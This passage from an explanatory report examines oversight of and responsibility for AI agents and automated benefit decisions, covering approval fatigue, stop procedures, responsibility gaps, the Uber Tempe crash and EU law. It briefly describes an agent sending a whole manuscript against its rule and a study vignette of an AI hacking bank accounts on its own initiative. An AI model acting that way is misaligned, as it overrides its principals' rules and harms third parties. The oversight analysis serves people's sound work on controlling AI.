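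A translation failure occurs when the rule the agent receives differs from the one in the agenda. This time she writes that only co-authors may see unpublished work unless the project's lead author agrees. The software stores her rule as a list of approved addresses, which has no place for the exception or the reason behind it. When a co-author leaves the project, the old address stays on the list and the agent keeps sending drafts to it.

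In a compliance failure, the agent receives the rule intact but does not follow it. For example, after a long exchange about an experiment, a correspondent asks for the data and the agent, against the rule, attaches the whole manuscript. Nothing outside the agent blocks the attachment.

An inspection failure lets any of these problems continue. For example, the log lists six manuscripts sent over two weeks, but the leader reads only a summary of how many messages the agent answered. Sometimes the cause is technical, because a log with a million entries may be accurate but too long for her to read.

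To find out which failure occurred, she can check in order whether the agenda contains the right rule, whether the agent received it unchanged, whether the agent broke it, and whether anybody read the log. Rewriting the agenda will help only if it lacks the right rule. If she skips these checks, she may keep giving stricter instructions to an agent that never received the original ones properly.

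### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that an agenda moves luck around without removing it, because the outcome of a difficult case then depends partly on whether the leader happened to anticipate it instead of whether the agent happens to act well. People might then treat her bad luck as her fault and call the agenda inadequate merely because something went wrong. Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains. They reply that she must explain herself whether or not she was at fault, and that her explanation may show that nobody could reasonably have expected her to foresee the problem.

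Another objection is that agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control, since an office could produce both on schedule without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda made of reasons is visibly different from a checklist, that real inspection means looking for patterns across many actions, and that the person in charge must answer for harm even if she completed every form. They concede that these features only make the illusion easier to recognise.

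An office can also test whether its agenda has any effect. It could change one provision in a copy of the system, such as the deadline for a payslip, and run the agent on old claims. If the letters stay the same, the provision is not controlling them. Baum and colleagues suggest trying draft agendas on simulated cases to find situations the draft would handle badly before they come up in real work.

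Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They think people must judge an agent's actions while it is working, because agents can take so many sequences of actions that nobody can list every failure beforehand. Current agents make this very difficult. Users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and approve its requests at the same time, and after enough requests they stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Mitchell and colleagues, long use of AI also weakens the critical judgement and expertise needed for oversight.

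They add that poor oversight might reinforce itself. If developers count each approval as a success and train on it, hasty approvals will lead to more confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage more hasty approvals. They suggest this loop is possible but do not measure it.

The two papers differ more in emphasis than in the remedies they propose. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend setting fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval, and reviewing a finished unit of work as a whole instead of each step. They add breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors and regular practice without AI. They answer the suggestion that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They welcome better displays and explanations but point out that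 neither cures fatigue after hours of approvals.

Their evidence of lasting harm, which includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, is less convincing than their account of fatigue. The colonoscopy trials described earlier found little sign of a permanent loss of skill. Still, they identify a weakness in relying on inspection. A leader who has not answered any student messages herself for a year may no longer notice a bad reply in the log. She could answer a few each week, for the same reason that the benefits reviewer judges some claims without seeing their scores.

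### What people do when they supervise agents

*Looks Fine to Me*, the study of hidden defects mentioned earlier, also shows how checking can fail. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the checks provided. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed.

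Most of them did try to check the code.

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Resolved the defect | 26, plus 2 resolved by other routes |

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check the code", would not necessarily have exposed the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, they resolved 51% of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the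 right risks.

The tasks were small and the researchers chose the defects, some of which were much harder to find than others, so the results do not show how often people miss errors by today's agents in real projects. They do suggest that an agenda should list the tests an agent's work must pass, such as the equal refund, because a tired person will not learn what to look for from a general instruction to review carefully.

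Developers already do much of their oversight before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits beforehand, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because the pieces were small, and talked most about reviewing the result.

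This division of effort resembles the one Baum and colleagues recommend, but several developers felt they had little influence over what the agent did. They found it hard to know how much detail to give, since a fact too obvious to mention to a colleague might be missing from the agent's plan. Reviewing code they had not written took longer, and after each correction they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so practices elsewhere may differ.

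Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite figures from two other studies on how much human involvement agents need. For the first, *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in use or on trial. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers deliberately gave up some capability to keep their systems reliable. In 74% of cases, they relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent, but this includes judging its quality during development and does not mean that somebody approved each result. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and warn against treating the percentages as fixed.

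If a reviewer in the benefits office checked the agent's work every ten steps, they would have 1,000 checks a month and just over eight minutes for each, which is more manageable than 10,000 approvals. But these checks may fall on trivial actions, so the office would do better to require one before the agent recommends stopping a payment.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule fixed in advance determined which verdicts went to a clinician. One system was right 72.8% of the time by itself and another 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. For every 1,000 audits, clinicians would have to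 review 96 more from the system that was slightly more accurate by itself.

The difference probably arises because the second system's errors were easier to pick out for review. If clinicians reviewed random cases and never made a mistake, reviewing 12% or 13% of cases would raise average accuracy to 76%. Both percentages are far higher than that. One likely reason is that Chatrath and colleagues require results on fresh cases to support the target statistically, which leaves a margin for chance. An office that set its escalation rule from average accuracy alone could therefore plan for far too few reviewers.

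Wang and colleagues also offer direct but weak evidence for setting limits beforehand. They studied 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In their analysis, a task contract, which fixes the goal, scope and permissions at the start, could have addressed the error in 67% of the runs, compared with 33% for human review. But an AI model made these judgements from the records, no human checked them, and nobody reran the tasks with a contract in place.

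### What a usable stop requires

Limits set in advance will eventually miss something, and someone will have to stop the agent. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a "safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure, but they need more than a button.

The office must name a person who may stop the agent without asking permission, and a deputy for when that person is away. Naming one person is especially important because Baum and colleagues developed their account of responsibility for a single person in charge, and say it does not yet cover institutions or several people who share the role. If "the office" is in charge, a caseworker who finds a fault on a Friday evening may not know whom to call. The named person must also be able to halt useful work over a false alarm without damaging their career, or they will wait until they are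 certain something is wrong.

The office also needs to know how long it takes to stop the agent. Staff can test how quickly the system carries out a halt order, but that is only the last part of the delay. Suppose the system takes 35 seconds to carry out the order, and the benefits agent is writing to all 10,000 claimants with the wrong deadline, at ten letters a minute.

| Part of the delay | Time | Letters sent meanwhile |
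|---|---|---|
| A caseworker notices the error | 2 hours | 1,200 |
| The caseworker reaches the manager who can stop the agent | 20 minutes | 200 |
| The system carries out the order | 35 seconds | About 6 |

A faster stop button would prevent at most six of the 1,406 wrong letters. Letting the caseworker stop the agent would prevent 200. A rule that paused the agent after the first 100 letters, until somebody had read a sample, would prevent more than 1,300.

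Finally, the office must decide what should happen after the agent stops. If the agent also releases payments, switching it off could leave thousands of people without money. In a safe state, normal payments would continue, no new letters would go out, the deadlines in earlier letters would no longer apply, and staff would have a list of everything the agent has sent.

Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state will often not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have worked in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop. Hardly any of those runs affected an outside system. When an agent does affect one, restoring its memory does not undo the effects, since "a sent message stays sent". The office would still have to write to the 1,406 claimants again with the right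 deadline.

If the agent stopped before receiving confirmation that a letter or payment had gone out, it may send it again when restarted. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside action in 53% of trials. Staff should compare the agent's list with the post room's and bank's records before they let it continue. They can practise the whole procedure with invented claims, timing it from the first wrong letter to the last.

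## Deciding who should answer for which failure

Stopping the agent does not settle who should answer for the 1,406 letters with the wrong deadline. The supplier may say that the office approved the deadline, the manager that the supplier recommended it, and the caseworker that she had no power to stop the agent. Some philosophers think that when machines learn for themselves, everybody involved may have a good excuse, leaving nobody responsible.

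### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias began his argument for a responsibility gap by considering ordinary machines. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The operating manual describes how the machine will behave, so when she switches it on, she takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine behaves in a way the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns her house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

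A machine that keeps learning in use doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting. The argument then runs as follows:

1. No manual can describe what the lift will learn, so the operator could not have predicted the delay.
2. The lift changed its own settings after installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted it either.
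3. The lift learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer cannot rule out mistakes without stopping it from learning.
4. Nobody therefore had enough control to be responsible for the delay.
5. Simpler machines cannot do the same work, and society will not give it up, so it has to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

Developers lose this control in stages. A programmer who writes every line can read the program, explain it and correct it. If she trains a neural network, she can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning while in use, earlier test results may no longer hold. And if it acts as an agent where she can't observe it, she may find out about a fault long after it has done harm.

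The benefits model is an easier case than the lift because it does not change between one round of training and the next, so the office can test the version it uses. The argument also has a weak point that affects the lift. Matthias accepts that people may know how often a machine goes wrong, but says this does not help assign responsibility because a good average does not rule out any particular error. Yet people often blame someone who knew only the general risk, such as a driver who speeds past a school every morning without knowing which child she might hit, or when. A manager who lowers the threshold is in much the same position. Matthias also concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a warning. If so, the gap covers only the harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care over the risks they could have known about.

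### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that each has its own causes.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom others can fairly blame | The analyst, the manager and the reviewer each have a good excuse for their part in stopping the farm worker's payment |
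| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to each other | The reviewer can tell the farm worker only that the score was high |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their conduct to a public forum | The director cannot tell parliament why the threshold is 70, because the supplier chose it and keeps its reasons secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | The analysts work on accuracy and never ask what happens to seasonal workers |

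A culpability gap causes practical problems. People who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A better explanation on the reviewer's screen would help her answer the farm worker but would not make the analysts think about seasonal workers. A compensation fund would pay claimants but would not give parliament any information. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect a single technical or legal fix to close all four gaps. They also point out that gaps can open without machine learning, since large bureaucracies have long produced them. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, yet the government failed to give the public a proper account of it.

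### Doubts about the gap

Other philosophers think Matthias exaggerated the problem. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, demanding reasons or correcting their behaviour, and Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs allows that gaps may occur, but argues that those who worry about them have not made clear when they arise or why they would be so bad.

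Another common reply is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) give the example of a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because she chose to drink. Similarly, somebody chose to install the benefits model. This reply works well for harm that the person could have expected when making the choice, but less well for harm that would have surprised any careful person, so it narrows the gap but may not close it.

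Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also reject the idea of responsibility gaps. In their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm, as with many accidents, or somebody such as a designer or regulator is indirectly to blame. They think people should worry instead about a "control gap", where a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Their view is useful for cases like the benefits office, which stops 120 valid claims a month even with a careful reviewer. The office should ask whether that number is acceptable before it asks whom to blame for any one of those mistakes.

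John Danaher sees some value in responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and leaving them to a machine could spare people a heavy psychological burden. Mainz and colleagues extend this to ordinary decisions with an example much like the benefits office. A government must choose whether caseworkers or an AI system will decide who receives aid, and both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. If caseworkers decide, some will be responsible for denying people money they are owed. This is bad for them because it can bring guilt, blame or punishment.

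Mainz and colleagues think that being responsible for wrongdoing is also bad in itself. They ask the reader to imagine that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are injured in a fight that one of them started. They think she should hope that Anna didn't start it, even if nobody will ever find out who did. They conclude that the government has one reason to prefer the machine, though other reasons may outweigh it. In a benefits office, other reasons probably do outweigh it. The government example assumes equal error rates, but people who have to answer for mistakes have a reason to make fewer of them, and the office would lose that incentive if it welcomed the responsibility gap.

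Maximilian Kiener assumes that gaps exist and asks whether somebody can close them voluntarily. A person can make herself answerable for a harm, before or after it occurs, by declaring that she will answer for it, much as she can give permission by saying so. She then owes the victims an account of the harm, but does not become liable to blame or punishment for something that was not her fault. The benefits office's director could make such a declaration for mistakes that even a careful official would not have prevented. The declaration would mean little, however, if the director knew nothing about the system and had no power to change it.

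### Many hands and moral crumple zones

People can escape blame even when they are at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, described earlier, in 1980, when he was writing about public officials. He argued that when a policy goes wrong, officials should be judged by their own contributions. He rejected holding the most senior official responsible for everything, or holding everybody responsible together, because both approaches ignore what each official did.

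When many people contribute to a failure, blame may reach nobody or land on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas an operator who absorbs the blame protects the system and the company behind it. The benefits reviewer could easily end up in this position if her name appeared on every stopped payment and no record showed who had chosen the threshold.

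### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup operator, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what went wrong.

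The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it ignored where she had been before, so it could not predict her path. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. By then it was too late to avoid the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to lessen an impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because its radar might interfere with the test equipment.

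Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards the phone for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent it.

Uber had done little to keep its operators attentive. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

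The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also mentioned that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had not supervised the testing adequately.

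In March 2019, Polk (2019), the prosecutor reviewing the case, concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

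The case only partly fits Elish's description. Vasquez had enough control to prevent the crash and broke a clear rule, so it was reasonable for her to answer for it. But Uber left her alone to watch a system that seldom needed her, a task that people do badly, and rarely checked whether she was doing it. After the crash, the company put two people in each car again, kept the Volvo's braking switched on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have braked in time to avoid Herzberg. Uber had at least as much power to prevent the death as Vasquez did. Criminal liability has its own requirements, so this does not prove that prosecutors should have charged the company, but it does show that the list of defendants is a poor guide to who could have prevented a harm.

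### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) presents a way to measure how much each factor mattered to a single outcome, whereas Douer and Meyer's measure, described earlier, averages a person's influence over many decisions. Under the usual test, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when there are more contributing factors than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, yet the votes clearly caused the win.

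Chockler and Halpern solve this by asking how much else would have to change first. The degree of responsibility of a factor is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor makes the difference. If the factor is not a cause at all, its degree is 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before the next vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote already decides it, so each has a degree of 1.

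| Situation in the benefits office | Factor | Other changes needed (k) | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outdated record, the threshold of 70 and the reviewer's confirmation were all needed to stop the payment | Each of the three | 0 | 1 |
| Two programs flagged the claim, and either flag would have been enough | Each flag | 1 | 1/2 |
| The same, but both programs used the same outdated record | The record | 0 | 1 |
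| Three caseworkers voted unanimously to stop the payment, and a majority would have been enough | Each vote | 1 | 1/2 |

The top row shows the farm worker's case. An up-to-date record would have lowered her score to 8, a threshold of 80 would have left her score of 73 unflagged, and the reviewer could have dismissed the flag. The three degrees add up to 3 because they are not shares of a fixed total, so the reviewer cannot lower her own degree by pointing out that the manager's choice was also necessary.

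The third row shows why it helps to look for shared causes. Each program's supplier could truthfully say that the payment would have stopped anyway, but the office could have kept it going by correcting one record. In the bottom row, a unanimous vote by a panel of 11 caseworkers gives each of them a degree of responsibility of only 1/6, so adding people to a decision can make the problem of many hands worse.

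A high degree of responsibility does not imply fault. The farm worker's second change of address also has a degree of 1, because her score would have been 55 without it, but she did nothing wrong by moving. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives they had out of the measure. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), who built on it to model everyday judgements, observe that people do not automatically blame whatever they see as a cause.

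The results also depend on how the analyst divides the situation into factors. In the 11–0 election, treating ten of the voters as a single factor raises the remaining voter's degree from 1/6 to 1/2. An office should therefore agree on its list of factors before it knows who would benefit from the results.

### What each person could have known

Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame takes account of what a person knows before she acts. Her degree of blame is the average of her degrees of responsibility in the situations she considers possible, weighted by how probable she thinks each situation is. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks that all ten rifles are equally likely to have the live bullet,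 each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

At a threshold of 70, 60% of the benefits model's flags are mistaken. If the reviewer confirms a flag without opening the file, her degree of blame for stopping a valid claim is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If she instead reads the file, phones the employer and reasonably concludes that the claim has only a 5% chance of being valid, her degree of blame is 0.05, even if the claim turns out to be valid.

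Taken literally, this would reward ignorance, since a reviewer who believed the model never made mistakes would have a degree of 0. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what a person should have known. They describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the medical literature documents the danger well, a court may judge the doctor as if he had known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure.

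The measure also differs before and after the event. Suppose the manager lowers the threshold from 80 to 70. If the reviewer dismisses four in five mistaken flags, the office will stop 60 valid claims a month instead of 18. Beforehand, the chance that this change will harm any particular person with a valid claim is about 0.4% (42 in 9,700). Afterwards, if the office has stopped someone's valid claim and her score is unknown, there is a 70% chance (42 in 60) that the lower threshold was the cause. The manager could truthfully say that harm to the farm worker was very unlikely, but harm to about 42 people like her was almost certain. It therefore makes more sense for managers to answer for the total and reviewers for individual files.

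### How people assign responsibility

When something goes wrong, people assign blame without using formulas, and experiments published in 2026 show that small changes in the arrangement between people and algorithms, or in how it is described, can shift that blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, who read about a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story did not show which member had caused the mistake.

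Participants held the person 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI system rather than another human. In the first study, they imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. The results suggest they did so because they thought the AI had less freedom to act. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and people may judge real mistakes differently from imagined ones.

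Participants in another set of experiments often blamed the AI more than the user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies, with 50 people in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants in the first study gave the AI a blame score of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. In the second study, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47 when the user had told the AI to hack the accounts.

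These results do not necessarily contradict those of Nyilasy and colleagues, because in one case participants had to guess who had made the mistake, and in the other they knew exactly what the AI had done. Carro and Lagnado also found that adding a developer to the story lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame for the basic scenario fell from 50 to 28, although the user had acted no differently. A company could presumably use this effect to its advantage by describing its system as a long chain of components.

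People's sense of their own responsibility depends on how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system offered each participant six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and participants could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants offered only one action felt less responsible than the rest, but they did not hold the developer significantly more responsible. Those offered two actions felt about as responsible as those offered six.

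Accuracy improved only when the support system left participants a single action, which was also when they felt least responsible. Faas and colleagues warn designers against responding with a pseudo-option, a second choice that nobody would sensibly pick. The participants had no experience overseeing drones, and no real drone crashed, but their feelings were reasonable. A benefits reviewer who could only press "confirm" would also have good reason to feel that the decision was not hers.

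Managers may not share that view. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant made decisions with an automated system while another watched. The decision-makers tended to blame the system for bad outcomes, while the observers gave too little weight to what the system could do. If an office waits until after a failure to decide who should answer for it, the decision will therefore depend partly on who is judging and how they heard about the failure.

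### A rule for assigning failures

The office can agree beforehand that, at each stage of the decision, whoever could have foreseen a kind of failure and prevented it most cheaply should answer for it. The office also names someone to answer for any failure this rule doesn't cover. The rule is based on the work of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the costs of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

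The rule needs some conditions to be fair. Nobody should answer for a failure they could not have prevented. "Could have foreseen" has to include what a reasonable person in that job would have found out, or people will avoid learning about problems. The burden of preventing a failure includes any harm that prevention would do elsewhere. A person still answers for her own carelessness, even if another party answers for the failure as a whole.

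**The outdated tax record.** Several people could have prevented the farm worker's loss.

| Change | Who could make it | Could they foresee the problem? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold any flag that rests on an old tax record until somebody updates it | Data manager | Yes, because the office knows that the records run three months late | A few days of programming, once |
| Phone the employer about every flag | Reviewer | Only if her screen shows the record's date | About 83 hours a month, at ten minutes a call |
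| Raise the threshold to 80 | Manager who sets it | Yes, in total numbers | 70 more wrong payments a month |
| Send a payslip with the claim | Farm worker | No, because nobody told her about the comparison | A few minutes |

The data manager should answer for this failure. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, since a seasonal worker who had moved three times would score 86. If the screen showed the date and the reviewer confirmed the flag without looking, she should answer for that, but the data manager should still explain why the program left her to catch such an easy mistake.

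The rule should apply only to the people and organisations that run the system. As the bottom row of the table shows, the people affected by a decision can often prevent a mistake with almost no effort if they know about it. If the rule covered them, an office could send claimants a vague warning and then hold them responsible for its own errors, much as the Australian government expected people to disprove Robodebt's calculations.

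Suppose a senior manager lowers the threshold to 60 and the office stops 112 more valid claims a month. The reviewer's name is on each of those decisions, but she now has 1,100 files a month and less than eight minutes for each. The manager could have foreseen the increase by trying the new threshold on a month of old claims, and could easily have prevented it by leaving the threshold alone. He should answer for it by explaining why stopping 40 more wrong payments was worth stopping those valid claims.

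Responsibility is less obvious if 60 was the supplier's default. The supplier should answer if it hid the error rates or prevented the office from testing the model. Otherwise the manager should still answer, because accepting a default without testing it is also a choice.

Years ago, an employer mistyped a tax number, so the tax record now credits a cleaner with a stranger's wages. The cleaner tells the reviewer that he never worked there, but he can't prove it, and she can find nobody to ask because the employer has since closed. She weighs the evidence carefully but wrongly confirms the flag.

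The data manager had no reason to expect this error, and the threshold was reasonable. Harm like this would remain in Matthias's gap, but the rule assigns it to the director as the named party. In Kiener's terms, the director is answerable without being at fault. She owes the cleaner an explanation and should make sure he gets his money back. She is also the right person to name because she can change policy across the office, for example by continuing to pay people whose cases nobody can resolve.

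The director should record what went wrong when she answers for the failure, so that the office can expect similar errors. Once the office knows that tax numbers get mistyped, the data manager can look for claimants with wages from two full-time jobs at once, and should answer for the error if nobody checks. If the director keeps having to answer for the same kind of mistake, the office has failed to give responsibility for it to the right person.

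## Putting the assignment into law, contracts and records

If the office assigns responsibilities only in its own policy, its staff have to follow that policy, but the company that supplied the model does not. The law divides some duties between the two organisations. The office has to settle the rest in its contract with the supplier and keep a record of which of its staff does what.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

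The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a software company built the benefits model and runs it on its own servers, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office had built the model itself, it would be both.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.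 For example, the software company could show the date of the tax record on the reviewer's screen and tell the office how much time each file needs.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer to appoint overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. Neither article mentions staff targets. An office that let its reviewer dismiss only 1% of flags would arguably break Article 26, because she would have little authority in practice, but a court would have to interpret "authority" that way. Telling overseers about over-reliance is also a weak safeguard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a similar warning did not stop recruiters and bankers from discriminating.

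Article 26 also makes the deployer responsible for the relevance of the input data, to the extent that it controls them. This fits the office's decision that its data manager should answer for outdated tax records, although the office might reply that the tax authority controls them. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the public authority that supervises such products. An office that had already decided to suspend new stops at 600 flags would find this duty much easier to meet.

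A deployer can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, in three ways under the European Commission's *Article 25* text:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently in this case.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. Moving the threshold within a range the supplier had planned for probably would not count, but retraining the model on the office's own files might.
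- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a general office assistant to score benefit claims.

The original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An office that adapted a general tool could therefore take on all the provider's duties without any right to the documents it needed to meet them.

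### When these duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits model, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

If a system was first sold or used before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. An office that started using its model in 2027 could therefore wait until then, and the farm worker would probably have to wait as long for her right to an explanation under the Act. A bank with an old credit-scoring system has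 no deadline as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid redesigning old systems, even when a new design would be safer.

### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it does not compensate anyone. Somebody who is harmed can sometimes claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

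A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This could be very hard to prove about a model on somebody else's server, so the directive helps claimants in two ways. First, once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer withholds that evidence. Second, if the manufacturer cooperates but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

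Suppose a company sells an app that recommends insulin doses using another firm's prediction model. In 2027 the app recommends twice the right dose to a user. She collapses, and her treatment and lost earnings come to 30,000 euros. She sues the app company, which refuses to hand over its logs, so the court presumes that the app was defective. A dangerous drop in blood sugar is typical of a dosing error, so the court also presumes that the defect caused her injury.

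If the firm's model was the defective part, both companies are liable and she can claim the full sum from either. The company that pays may then try to recover some of it from the other under national law. Suppose a national court would assign two thirds of the loss to the firm whose model was defective.

| Situation | User receives (euros) | App company bears | Model firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
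| Both companies can pay | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The model firm is bankrupt | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| The model firm is a small business, and the app company agreed not to pursue it | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
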